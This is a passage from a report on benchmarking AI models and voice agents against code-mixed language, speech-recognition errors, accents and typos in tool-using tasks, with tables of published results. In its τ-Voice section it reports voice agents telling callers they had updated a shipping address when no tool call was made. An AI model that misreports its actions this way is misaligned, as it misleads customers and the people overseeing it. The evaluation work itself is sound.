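| Language | Pap. | Pap. | Pap. | Pap. | Pap. | Pap. | Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| Meaning | as | head | of | school | or | in | policy | education | inspection |

Papiamentu is the matrix language here because it supplies the grammar, including small words such as "di" and "den". Dutch, which supplies only nouns, is the embedded language. The matrix language can change within a sentence. Nadia Brandt's "The switch is broken y nadie ha contestado mis emails" starts with an English clause and continues with a Spanish one ("and nobody has answered my emails") that embeds the English noun "emails".

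Researchers measure the density of mixing in two ways:

code-mixing index = (words outside the most frequent language + switch points) / all words

switch-point fraction = switch points / boundaries between words

Brandt's sentence has five words in each language and switches twice, so its index is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7 and its switch-point fraction is 2/9, or about 0.22. If the same ten words alternated between the languages, the fraction would be 1 and the index would be 1.4. The index isn't a percentage, because it can exceed 1.

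Many people also write one language in another's script. A Hindi speaker might type "mujhe lamp wapas karna hai" ("I want to return the lamp") because Latin letters are easier to type. Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling ("vapas" is as good as "wapas"), so a typo program or a spellchecker has no correct form to compare a word with.

### How programs and models mix languages

The simplest method is to replace words using a bilingual dictionary. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) replaced some of the nouns, verbs and other content words in Hindi questions with English ones, but left pronouns, conjunctions and other grammatical words in Hindi. Dictionary replacement ignores context, so it might translate the "switch" on Brandt's lamp as "cambio", Spanish for a change.

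Alignment reduces this risk. A program takes the same sentence in both languages, works out which words correspond, and swaps them. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with nouns, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark the places to switch and fill them from the other sentence. GPT-4o chose the two-step version for every language, though its judgments may differ from a bilingual reader's.

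Two linguistic theories guide where a simulated message switches languages. In Myers-Scotton's matrix language model, the matrix language supplies the grammar of the clause, and words from the embedded language must fit it. Poplack's equivalence constraint allows a switch only where the structures of both languages match. The adjective comes before the noun in English ("the white lamp") but after it in Spanish ("la lámpara blanca"), so "the white lámpara" breaks Spanish word order and "la lámpara white" breaks English word order.

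Random word replacement follows neither theory. It could turn "nobody has answered my emails" into "nobody ha answered mis emails". Bilinguals would understand this sentence but would be very unlikely to write it, because in an English clause they normally keep the auxiliary and the possessive in English and switch a noun or a whole phrase instead.

A tester can also just ask a model for mixed text. Yang and Chai (2025), in *CodeMixBench*, gave GPT-4 Turbo parallel sentences and told it to swap words or phrases where the structures match. They then discarded texts with too little mixing, a changed meaning or a poor naturalness score, but models did the checking. (Another *CodeMixBench* (2025) tests programming from mixed instructions.)

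### What speakers find natural and what models answer best

In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write four mixed versions of each of 1,000 hard factual questions. Their test, CodeMixQA, pairs English with 12 languages and also presents four of these pairs (those with Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu) in Latin letters, for a total of 16 variants. Native speakers rated a sample on a five-point scale, and 11 models answered the questions. The scores are F1 values out of 100.

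| Version | Average model score | Naturalness | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 16.9 | | |
| Mixed, English grammar | 14.9 | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Mixed, "natural" switching | 14.6 | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| Mixed, random switching | 14.5 | 3.53 | 4.27 |
| Mixed, grammar of the other language | 14.4 | 3.88 | 4.45 |

Winata and colleagues report an average relative loss of about 11% on a hard quiz, where the average score fell by only 2.3 points. GPT-4.1, which is now old but was the best model they tested, fell from 40.1 to 36.8. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 28.3 to 22.2.

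Speakers found the version with English grammar the least natural, but models answered it best. The gap between the best and worst mixed versions is only half a point on average, and three of the 11 models did better with the other language's grammar. Still, a tester who generates mixed messages with English grammar risks getting text that is unnatural and a little too easy for the models.

The speakers gave random switching surprisingly good ratings, probably because GPT-5.2 avoids the worst places to switch even when told to switch freely. A program that actually picked words at random would presumably score lower.

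The paper also reports that denser mixing goes with smaller losses. This roughly holds across the four versions, since the English-grammar version has the highest average density. But that version also differs in its grammar and probably contains more English, and either difference could explain its score. The pattern does not hold across languages. Toba Batak and Marathi are the most densely mixed with English, yet both are among GPT-4.1's three weakest pairs in their usual scripts. Speakers rated the Toba Batak questions at most 2.71 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, so part of the loss in that language comes from GPT-5.2's poor writing.

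The script had no consistent effect on scores. On Bengali-English questions, Gemma 3 12B scored 7.4 in Bengali script and 9.7 in Latin letters, while gpt-oss-20b scored 17.7 in Bengali script and 11.8 in Latin letters.

If a model does worse on a mixture of Marathi and English than on English alone, the cause may be the mixing itself or the model's weaker Marathi. To tell which, testers also need to ask the same questions in Marathi alone.

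### English words help and foreign words hurt

Mohamed and colleagues made that comparison for four languages. They tested eight open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on reading comprehension, exam questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows average accuracy in percent for Arabic and German.

| Model and language | All in that language | That language with English nouns | English with that language's nouns | All English |
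|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 35 | 48 | 47 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 38 | 44 | 48 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arabic | 61 | 66 | 66 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, German | 67 | 67 | 66 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, German | 68 | 68 | 66 | 69 |

Foreign nouns in English text lowered accuracy in every model. English nouns in the other languages raised accuracy or left it unchanged, and the only exception was a one-point drop. In the Arabic rows, the mixed versions score between pure Arabic and pure English, as one would expect if these models do better the more English a text contains.

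In the German rows, mixing itself also seems to lower scores slightly. English with German nouns scores below both pure languages, one or two points below German. Models like these are therefore unlikely to have much trouble with a bilingual customer who uses English product names in German, though they may have slightly more with one who uses German nouns in English.

Replacing a random 20% or so of the words did about as much harm as carefully replacing nouns, and slightly less for Llama 3.1 70B. This might mean that grammatical switching doesn't help a model, but the two tests replaced different numbers of words, so the comparison is inconclusive. Drawing the foreign nouns from four languages at once didn't reliably do more harm than drawing them from two.

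*MuBench* (2025) mixed languages more crudely, by putting the instructions, the question and the answer options in different languages. There too, small models often scored above their average on single-language prompts, because some of the text was in English. Larger models gained less.

The choice of language mattered more in CodeMixBench. GPT-4o scored 85.6% on exam questions in English, 86.3% on versions that GPT-4 Turbo had mixed with Spanish, and 70.8% on versions mixed with Tamil. Yang and Chai's filters may have left different questions for each language pair, so the small gain with Spanish means little, but the drop of nearly 15 points with Tamil is too large to dismiss for that reason. On school arithmetic, GPT-4o lost only about two points on average across four languages.

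### Instructions and tuning

Mohamed and colleagues tried two remedies for foreign nouns in English text. The simpler one was to add a sentence before each question explaining that the text mixes languages. This raised Qwen2.5 72B's score from 65–66% to 70–72%, above its 69% on plain English, but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 67% to 50% with Chinese nouns. They don't report scores for plain English questions with a comparable instruction, so it isn't clear how much of either change has to do with mixing languages.

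The other remedy was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B about 14,600 examples in which it had to write a mixed-language text from an English sentence and its translation. Mixing had lowered the model's score by up to 11 points, and fine-tuning recovered three or four of them. Llama was the only model that got both remedies, and the one-sentence instruction had made it worse. For the Qwen models, that instruction was enough.

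### Mandarin questions with English names

Accuracy fell much more when questions were spoken. *CS3-Bench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven speech models on 362 factual questions in Mandarin that contain English words, many of them names. A speech synthesiser read the questions aloud. The table compares the models' accuracy, in percent, on these questions and on an all-English version.

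| Model | English | Mandarin with English words | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VocalNet-ML | 77.1 | 26.2 | -50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.8 | 42.0 | -34.8 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 61.6 | 28.2 | -33.4 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 67.7 | 37.9 | -29.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.8 | 51.4 | -28.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 80.4 | 52.8 | -27.6 |
| VITA-Audio-Plus-Vanilla | 49.5 | 37.0 | -12.4 |

The paper's text says six models lost 30 points or more, but its figures show that only three did and three others came close. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

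These losses overstate the effect of mixing in ordinary speech. The researchers kept only questions that are hard to phrase in Mandarin alone, which favours rare foreign names, and they trace many of the wrong answers to misheard English words. The questions also have no pure Mandarin version, so the losses include any that Mandarin alone would cause. On 200 everyday queries with common English expressions, the models understood between 64.5% and 87.5%, which is still poor for a voice assistant.

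### Simulated users who change language

All of these tests use single questions. Tests in which a simulated user switches languages during a conversation are very hard to find, and there may be none yet for tool-using tasks.

A few benchmarks come close to testing messages that mix languages. In one setting of *SEATauBench* (2026), the simulated user and the agent speak a Southeast Asian language while the tools, the policy and the database stay in English. Another setting mixes languages in the tool descriptions but not in the customer's messages. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) simulates callers in six languages, but each call uses only one. *J-tau* (2026) reproduces instructions for a simulated user to speak only Japanese but keep order numbers and fixed system values in English. A real customer would do much the same because the database requires it, so such a test can't show how an agent handles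 customers who switch languages by choice.

The students in the Caribbean study mostly switched languages between messages, which gives some idea of what to simulate. Only 13 of their 479 messages contained more than one language. However, 28 to 67% of the students, depending on the topic and the chatbot, changed language at least once in a five-minute conversation. Bush and colleagues conclude that an assistant shouldn't detect the language once and then stick to it.

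People may mix languages more in other settings. The chatbot opened every conversation in English and answered each message entirely in one language, which may have reduced mixing because people tend to adapt to whoever they are talking to. In *PingPong* (Farhansyah, Zhafran and colleagues, 2026), people who were encouraged to mix languages while chatting with each other did so far more. In the Indonesian-English chats, for example, the language changed at an average of 30% of word boundaries (a switch-point fraction of 0.30).

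That study also shows that a simulator can switch languages about as often as people do and still sound wrong. In two-person chats, the switch-point fraction was 0.313 for GPT-4o's dialogues and 0.306 for the human ones, but raters preferred the human ones, by 2.73 to 2.18. This preference may have little to do with language, since GPT-4o also made the speakers take turns too neatly and write messages of similar length.

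A test like τ-bench could easily include a customer who switches languages. The simulated user could write its first message in English, answer the agent's next question in Spanish and leave the order number unchanged. The tester would also need to run the same conversation entirely in English and entirely in Spanish, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the agent had trouble with switching or was just weak in Spanish.

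Scoring an assistant only by the database would miss faults in its replies. *OLA* (2026) found that models answering Korean-English messages sometimes insert words from an unrelated language, such as Chinese. *BabelArena* (2026), a multilingual test of agents, counts unwanted language mixing in a reply as an error.

Test designers need to decide in advance which languages to accept in free-text arguments. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) requires a value that comes from the user to be in the user's language, unless the tool specifies another. If Nadia Brandt writes half in Spanish and half in English, that rule doesn't determine whether the reason for her return should be "broken switch" or "interruptor roto", so the answer key has to accept both.

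## Speech recognition errors and voice agents

If Nadia Brandt phones the shop instead of typing, her spelling no longer matters, but the agent has to get her name and order number from her speech. In the faulty transcript of her message, "sixteen" became "sixty". The agent's design determines how a mistake like this reaches the database.

In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the user's words into a transcript, a text model processes it and makes the tool calls, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. The recogniser can introduce errors into the transcript. The text model doesn't receive the audio, so if the last two digits of a number were unclear, it gets only "8460", which looks as certain as the rest of the message. The recogniser also has to detect when the user has finished speaking, and if it registers the end too early, a correction at the end of the sentence comes too late.

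A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and answers in audio, so it can use the caller's tone and pauses and doesn't depend on a transcript. It can still misrecognize words, as several such models did with English names in Mandarin questions, and the mistake may only become visible in the tool call. Testers of a cascaded system, which transcribes speech before generating a reply, can compare the transcript with what the caller said. With a speech-to-speech model, they often can't tell whether it misrecognized a number or recognized it correctly and then copied it wrongly.

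### Why word error rate misleads

The usual measure of a recogniser's mistakes compares the transcript with the words the caller actually said:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

The table applies it to three calls from Nadia Brandt, counting the order number as one word.

| What she says | What the recogniser gets wrong | Word error rate | What the agent looks up |
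|---|---|---|---|
| Her 25-word message | One digit of the order number | 1/25 = 4% | The wrong order |
| The same message with "uh" once | Her surname, the lamp and the order number | 3/26 = 12% | The wrong order |
| The same message with "um" ten times | All ten fillers are missing | 10/35 = 29% | The right order |

The transcript with the highest error rate is the only harmless one. The error rate counts every word equally, but the tool call depends on only a few of them.

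A more useful measure is how many protected values arrive intact. Long values are more likely to fail, because one wrong character spoils the whole value. If a recogniser gets each character right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get an eight-character order number entirely right only 85% of the time. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) uses 300 recordings of 85 people to test whether recognisers recover such values exactly, including email addresses, product codes and account numbers. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) tests how an agent handles an uncertain value. In most of its 200 tasks, the agent has to get one missing database entry from a caller, and it decides for itself when to check the spelling.

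In the telecom and retail conversations examined in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), speech recognisers made most of their errors on names, numbers, web addresses and email addresses. Agents often misheard phone numbers even when callers gave them in the requested format, which led to repeated questions and more transfers to human staff.

### Four ways to imitate recognition errors

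| Method | What it reproduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the text by rule | Fillers, lost punctuation, words that sound alike | The tester has to guess which words a recogniser would confuse |
| Synthesise speech and transcribe it | The output of a real recogniser | The voice is unusually clear |
| Add noise and telephone compression to synthetic speech | Errors caused by the line and the surroundings | The speaker still articulates perfectly |
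| Record people | Real pronunciation and hesitation | It is expensive, and a recording can't answer the agent's questions |

The first method is by far the cheapest and works with any written test. It simulates only a cascade, because a speech-to-speech model does not take a transcript as input.

Hu and colleagues built the second method into HIVE but left it out of their results. They argue that synthetic speech is so clear that a recogniser transcribes it almost exactly, so the test would mostly measure the synthesiser's quality. In their example, the transcript of a rambling question about pads of paper keeps every word and loses only the capitals and punctuation.

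The objection is weaker once the tester degrades the audio. Standard telephone compression takes 8,000 samples per second, which removes all sound above 4,000 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies. Agents do mishear synthetic callers on such a line. But those errors come from the line, and real callers also cause errors by mumbling, trailing off and running words together. A tester with recordings of real calls could count how often the recogniser confuses particular words and have a program make the same substitutions at the same rates.

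A speech synthesiser can also say a value wrongly, so the agent gets blamed for the caller's mistake. *EVA-Bench* has a judge compare the synthesised speech with the intended text, letter by letter for codes. For example, adding a second S when spelling "K O L T S F" counts as an error.

### What a model does to a spoken question

Hu and colleagues had a small model rewrite written questions as speech transcripts in two styles. The conversational transcripts were full of fillers, false starts and self-corrections, while those in the style of a prepared talk had few. They then imitated dictation tools by cleaning up the transcripts in four ways. In one version a program only deleted the fillers, in two others a model tightened the wording, and in the last a model compressed the transcript into brief textbook form. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, averaged over the same five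 small models and six question sets used to test typing errors.

| Version of the question | All questions | Questions judged to have kept their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared talk | -4.1% | -3.7% |
| Conversational | -7.4% | -7.0% |
| Conversational, fillers deleted | -7.6% | -6.7% |
| Conversational, tightened by Qwen2.5-7B | -7.0% | -5.5% |
| Conversational, tightened by Llama-3.1-8B | -8.1% | -6.4% |
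| Conversational, compressed | -24.1% | -14.9% |
| Mean | -9.7% | -7.4% |

The mean loss of 9.7% depends heavily on compression. Without it, the other five average 6.8%.

Deleting the fillers from the conversational transcripts did not improve accuracy. It was 0.2 percentage points lower than with the fillers left in, a difference that could easily be chance. But adding fillers to a clean written question lowered accuracy by 4.4%, so fillers do some harm by themselves. Hu and colleagues conclude that the transcripts have several faults, any one of which is enough to cause errors.

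The main problem seems to be sentence structure. The conversational version strings facts together with commas, and deleting "um" doesn't separate them. The researchers read 17 arithmetic failures in which the rewrite had kept the meaning. The model dropped a fact or applied it to the wrong thing in 11 of them, lost track of the final question in five, and never miscalculated. In one problem, a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and the model has to work out how many plays are left in total on two DVDs that have been played 356 and 135 times. Llama-3.1-8B correctly computed (1000 − 356) + (1000 − 135) = 1509 from the written version. With the spoken version, it applied the limit to both DVDs together and got 1000 − (356 + 135) = 509.

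Removing all capitals and punctuation from the written questions lowered accuracy by only 2.7%, so missing punctuation is a small part of the problem.

Compression causes different errors. It cut the average length from 41 words to 26, reordered the question and sometimes changed its meaning. Hu and colleagues advise makers of dictation tools to delete hesitations sparingly and not to restructure what the user said. This is sensible, although a 7-billion-parameter model did the compressing, and a stronger one would probably lose less.

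In HIVE, speech did more harm than typing errors only when the model had to construct an answer. Accuracy on arithmetic and programming tasks was 6 to 7 points lower with spoken versions than with typing errors, but there was no difference on multiple-choice questions. Agents also have to construct tool calls, so their results may be closer to those for arithmetic and programming. However, HIVE didn't test any agents, and its transcripts contain no errors from a real speech recogniser.

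### τ-Voice

*τ-Voice* (March 2026) tests voice agents on whole phone calls. It has 278 customer service tasks: 114 in retail, 50 for an airline and 114 in telecom. GPT-4.1 writes the customer's words and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. Both sides send and receive audio in steps of 200 milliseconds, so they can talk at the same time. The call runs in simulated time, which gives GPT-4.1 time to generate a reply without leaving an unnatural silence. The simulated customer receives the agent's words as text, so only the agent can mishear.

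The researchers tested three speech-to-speech models: OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, Google's gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio and xAI's grok-voice-agent. They instructed all three to ask callers to spell names, emails and order numbers. In the clean condition, callers had American accents, didn't interrupt, and called from a quiet place, though still over a compressed phone line. The realistic condition added other accents, background noise, audio dropouts and interruptions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with clean audio before the slash and realistic audio after it.

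| Tasks | GPT-5 in text | GPT-4.1 in text | OpenAI voice | Google voice | xAI voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 81 | 76 | 71 / 45 | 45 / 30 | 48 / 39 |
| Airline | 83 | 53 | 48 / 40 | 28 / 30 | 46 / 36 |
| Telecom | 90 | 34 | 28 / 21 | 20 / 18 | 58 / 40 |
| Average | 85 | 54 | 49 / 35 | 31 / 26 | 51 / 38 |

The voice agents complete 31 to 51% of tasks in clean audio and 26 to 38% in realistic audio, compared with 85% for GPT-5 in text. Mishearing is not the only cause of this gap, because GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, which a voice agent has little time to do. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first, is only three points ahead of the best voice agent in clean audio, and xAI's voice agent did much better than GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. Hearing probably matters most on shop tasks, where agents must collect many names, emails and order numbers, but even there the gap could reflect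 differences between the models. A cascade with GPT-4.1 as its text model would be a fairer comparison, and the researchers suggest adding cascades.

Two raters examined 91 failed calls. Of these, 43 were on tasks that two text models had completed but most of the voice agents had failed even in clean audio. The other 48 were on tasks that most of the voice agents had completed in clean audio but not in realistic audio. The raters attributed 14 failures to the simulated customer and 77 to the agent. Of the agent's failures, 29 were logic errors and 26 were transcription errors. In another 12, the agent made something up, such as saying "I've updated your shipping address" when it had made no tool call. In the remaining 10, the agent stopped responding or ran out of time.

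About a third of the agents' failures were mishearings. These often came early in the call, when the agent has to identify the customer. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out, and without the right name they couldn't do anything else.

### Accent, noise and interruptions

The researchers separated these effects by adding one change at a time to the clean shop calls. "Noise" includes muffled sound and lost audio. "Turn-taking" covers interruptions, coughs, "mm-hmm" and remarks to someone else in the room. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

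| Condition | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71 | 45 | 48 | 55 |
| Clean with noise | 67 | 40 | 46 | 51 |
| Clean with accents | 60 | 44 | 30 | 44 |
| Clean with turn-taking | 57 | 33 | 52 | 47 |
| All three | 45 | 30 | 39 | 38 |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but the effect varied widely between providers. xAI's agent lost 18 points and OpenAI's lost 11, while Google's lost only one. Turn-taking was the most harmful factor for both OpenAI's and Google's agents. Noise alone lowered each agent's score by only two to four points, though people would probably expect it to matter most.

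Each of the 114 tasks accounts for 0.9 points. xAI's loss with accents amounts to about 20 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. Its four-point gain with turn-taking is only four or five tasks and is probably chance. Chance may also explain why xAI's agent did better with all three changes together than with accents alone. The researchers suggest that the other changes partly compensate for accents, but noise and interruptions seem unlikely to help an agent understand speech.

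The accents are also synthetic, and the researchers call these results indicative rather than definitive. Each accent comes from a different artificial voice with its own speaking style, so changing the accent also changes the style.

Loudness could matter too. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026), a later test of voice agents, found that some synthetic voices didn't register as speech. At the default detection threshold, one voice never triggered the agent in 27 sessions, and in 67 of 128 simulated calls the agent greeted the caller and then fell silent. Lowering the threshold mostly solved the problem. In *τ-Voice*, the raters classed only five of the 91 failures as unresponsive agents, so undetected speech is unlikely to explain much of its accent effect.

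### Japanese dialects in speech and in writing

An accent changes only pronunciation, but a dialect also changes words and grammar. In the Tsugaru dialect of northern Japan, for example, "annoying" is "taigi" instead of the standard "mendokusai". *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that perform poorly on a dialect in writing also perform poorly on it in speech.

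The researchers took four text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and made a speech version of each by connecting it to the part of the speech recogniser Whisper that processes sound. The text and speech versions both translated sentences in 20 Japanese dialects into English. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. They then divided the score for dialect by the score for the same sentences in standard Japanese, so a ratio of 1 means that dialect did not lower the score.

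The ratios ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 in writing and from 0.64 to 0.78 in speech, and were lower in speech in seven of eight comparisons. Across models and dialects, the written and spoken ratios correlated at r = 0.85, or 0.91 when a second measure that compares meaning was used. A written test can therefore indicate which dialects a speech model will handle badly, at least when the speech model is built on the same text model.

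It can't show how large the loss in speech will be. Further training the system's Whisper component on dialect speech raised the ratios for most dialects, including Tsugaru, so part of the loss comes from how the model processes the sound.

One serious flaw in the comparison is that people recorded the dialect sentences, but the standard ones used synthetic speech because no recordings of them existed. The spoken ratio therefore mixes the effect of dialect with the difference between human and synthetic voices. Some spoken ratios are well above 1, which the researchers attribute to the synthetic speech.

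### People who change their minds mid-sentence

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 requests recorded by 12 native and non-native English speakers, mostly with the microphones built into their own devices. The recordings contain fillers, pauses, hesitations, false starts and self-corrections, and each request needs one or more tool calls. The speakers performed scenarios they had been given, so their hesitations may be partly acted.

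The researchers tested five speech-to-speech models and a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a synthesiser. The table shows the percentage of requests in which the agent made exactly the right tool calls.

| System | All recordings | With fillers | With self-corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime 1.5 | 60 | 62 | 59 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54 | 59 | 35 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49 | 62 | 47 |
| Cascade | 45 | 45 | 18 |
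| Grok | 43 | 48 | 29 |
| Ultravox 0.7 | 41 | 41 | 35 |

In one recording, a traveller asks for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes the request to Milan on June 3. GPT-Realtime searched for the Milan flight. Gemini Live 3.1 made its tool call more than two seconds before the traveller had finished, and searched for Rome. The cascade also searched for Rome, which Lin and colleagues attribute to Whisper finalising the transcript before the correction arrived. A written test would miss both failures because a text model receives the whole sentence at once.

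The self-correction percentages fit a count of 17 recordings, with GPT-Realtime succeeding on ten and the cascade on three. The difference is large, but the sample is very small. Lin and colleagues attribute the cascade's lower scores to recognition errors because, they say, both systems share an underlying language model. But GPT-Realtime 1.5 came out in February 2026 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the newer system may be better at using tools. The cascade also did slightly better overall than two of the speech-to-speech models, so taking in audio directly does not guarantee a better result.

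The table compares systems fairly because they were all tested on the same recordings, but it doesn't measure how much fillers and self-corrections hurt performance, since nobody recorded the same requests without them. GPT-4o judges the values in each tool call and accepts numbers within 5% of the right one, which is reasonable for a rent limit but too lenient for an account number.

### Newer voice models

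Voice models have improved since these tests. In Sierra's later *τ-Voice* figures, the best score rose from 30% for an OpenAI model from August 2025 to 67% for an xAI model about eight months later. The newer score is well above the best average in the March paper, but still below the best text models' score of about 85%.

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 scores 15.2% higher than version 1.5 on Big Bench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, and 13.8% higher on instruction following in Audio MultiChallenge. OpenAI also says the model retains proper nouns better. Neither benchmark score measures whether an order number is entered in the database correctly.

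Bhosale and colleagues measured something close to this by testing five newer models in phone calls to a bank, an insurer, a travel company, a healthcare provider and a delivery firm. The callers had synthetic voices, and the line was noisy and compressed. The table shows the word error rate for credentials, such as the details callers give to prove their identity, and the share of calls in which the agent completed the task.

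| Model | Word error rate on credentials | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 10.4% | 48.0% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 14.4% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 15.5% | 37.9% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 33.3% | 1.3% |

Voice agents that mishear less usually complete more tasks, but accurate recognition isn't enough. GPT-Realtime-2.1 made clearly fewer recognition errors than Grok but completed no more tasks. Nova 2 Sonic made no tool calls in more than half of its conversations, which has little to do with mishearing.

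The pooled error rate was 17.1%, which Bhosale and colleagues describe as about one credential in six misheard. That is right only if each credential counts as a single word. If a credential has several words and each can be misheard separately, the share of misheard credentials is higher.

A sixth setting, in which the agent guides a pedestrian through a city, brings the best overall score to 49.0%. The 67% in Sierra's figures comes from different tasks and a different simulated caller, so the two results are compatible. Bhosale and colleagues ran GPT-Realtime-2.1 on the same tasks with three language models writing the caller's words. It completed 27% of them with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the caller, 38% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 58% with Claude Sonnet 5. There were only 45 calls with each, but the 31-point spread is larger than any agent's loss in *τ-Voice* from accents, noise and interruptions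 combined. A tester measuring the effect of a bad line therefore has to use the same caller model on good and bad lines.

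## Tool-using agents given altered instructions

An agent in a text chat doesn't face speech recognition errors, but it still has to turn customers' messages into exact tool calls. A misspelled or reworded message can cause several kinds of errors in a call, some of which the agent and customer can correct later in the conversation.

### From a misspelled word to a failed task

The agent may copy the mistake into a tool call. Suppose Nadia Brandt signs her message "Nadia Bradnt" and the agent searches for a customer of that name. The search finds nobody, which is fairly harmless because the agent can see that something is wrong. It can try the more likely spelling or ask for her email address. A mistyped order number does more harm if it matches another order. The lookup then succeeds, and the agent has to notice that the order contains the wrong item or belongs to someone else. Free text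 often gets no check. If the agent enters "swtich brokn" as the reason for a return, the return goes through and the misspelling stays in the database.

Zhou and colleagues matched the alterations in AgentRobustBench to faults that developers had reported in real software. In one report about LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents, a user's typo ended up in the name of the tool the model called. No tool had that name, and the program crashed. In another report, a user asked for a summary of a document and the agent picked a search tool instead of the intended one. The developers fixed this by rewriting the tool descriptions, so the user's wording was only part of the cause.

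Agents can also do too little, for example by treating a polite request for a return as a question about the return policy. In a live chat, Brandt would probably answer "Yes, please return it", and the task would still succeed.

An early mistake can also affect later steps. An agent that picks the wrong order will quote the wrong refund and return the wrong item, even if it does everything else correctly. The customer's best chance to stop this is when the agent reads the details back and asks for confirmation.

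All these repairs need a user who can answer. Most tests of altered instructions don't include one, so they measure only how often an alteration causes a first mistake.

### Typos and tool descriptions in AgentRobustBench

Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models on the 199 single requests in AgentRobustBench and on versions of those requests altered in 22 ways. Twenty were open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including two that they had trained on altered tasks. The other was OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced.

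They report that altering what the agent reads lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points in every model. This figure is an average over four kinds of alteration, two of which change only the tools' documentation, not the user's request. The table shows the change for each kind in percentage points.

| What changes | Average of 21 models | Range | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in the request | -7.7 | -13.1 to -3.0 | -9.0 |
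| Reworded request | -2.1 | -8.5 to +1.0 | -8.5 |
| Reworded tool descriptions | -0.3 | -4.5 to +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Reworded parameter descriptions | -0.7 | -5.0 to +1.5 | -3.0 |

Typos lowered accuracy in all 21 models, by an average of about 15 tasks out of 199. The 95% interval around each model's loss extends about nine percentage points either way, so for most models it includes zero. However, the intervals are as wide as they would be if the clean and misspelled requests were unrelated tasks, and comparing each model's results on the two versions of each task would probably narrow them. The agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all received the same misspelled requests. A few requests damaged by typos, such as the hospital booking for "Jonh", could lower every model's score.

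Larger models did not lose fewer points than smaller ones. Qwen3-32B lost 10.1 points, while Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters lost only 3.0, although Llama started from 51.8% and so had fewer points to lose. Rewording lowered o4-mini's score by 8.5 points and no other model's by more than 5.0, but there were so few tasks that this difference could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues say that wrong arguments under these alterations typically repeat the corrupted text. Their counts of error types cover runtime failures, so it isn't clear how many of the 15 lost tasks failed this way. In 51 of the 199 tasks, the scoring rule compares only the tool's name, so a misspelled argument doesn't lower the score.

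### Misleading tools and runtime errors

Two other groups of alterations lowered accuracy much more. Misleading information about the tools reduced it by roughly 40 points, and errors while a tool was running reduced it by roughly 30. Both figures depend heavily on how the tests work.

To mislead the models, Zhou and colleagues add a near-copy of the right tool, give the tools prices or response times, and have the user ask for the cheapest or quickest option. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost. In four versions of this test, o4-mini lost 10 to 16 points. It lost about 60 in the other two because the right tool has an abbreviated name. In one example, the correct choice is "mut_type.find", but the list still includes "mutation_type.find", the right answer in the clean version. The losses also aren't paired differences,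 because the clean score covers all 199 tasks and only some of them have a misleading version.

In the runtime error test, the agent's first tool call returns an error message. The agent gets full credit if it then calls the right tool again and none if it gives up. Trying again makes sense after a timeout, which lowered o4-mini's score by 8.5 points. It makes little sense when the login details are invalid or the agent has sent too many requests. Those two errors lowered o4-mini's score by 61 and 64 points, and the other four lowered it by 4 to 19. An agent that tells the user to try again later fails the test, even though that is sometimes the right response.

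A loss of nearly eight points caused by two to four typing errors still matters to a company whose customers type on phones, even if a misleading tool list would do more harm.

### How much of the loss is due to scoring?

In a 2025 study of function calling, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found larger losses from altered input. They reworded requests and changed the set of available tools in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, one of the five tests from which AgentRobustBench takes its tasks. According to Zhou and colleagues, performance fell by 13 to 19%, and many of the errors were argument values that didn't match the answer key. This range covers both kinds of change, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from rewording.

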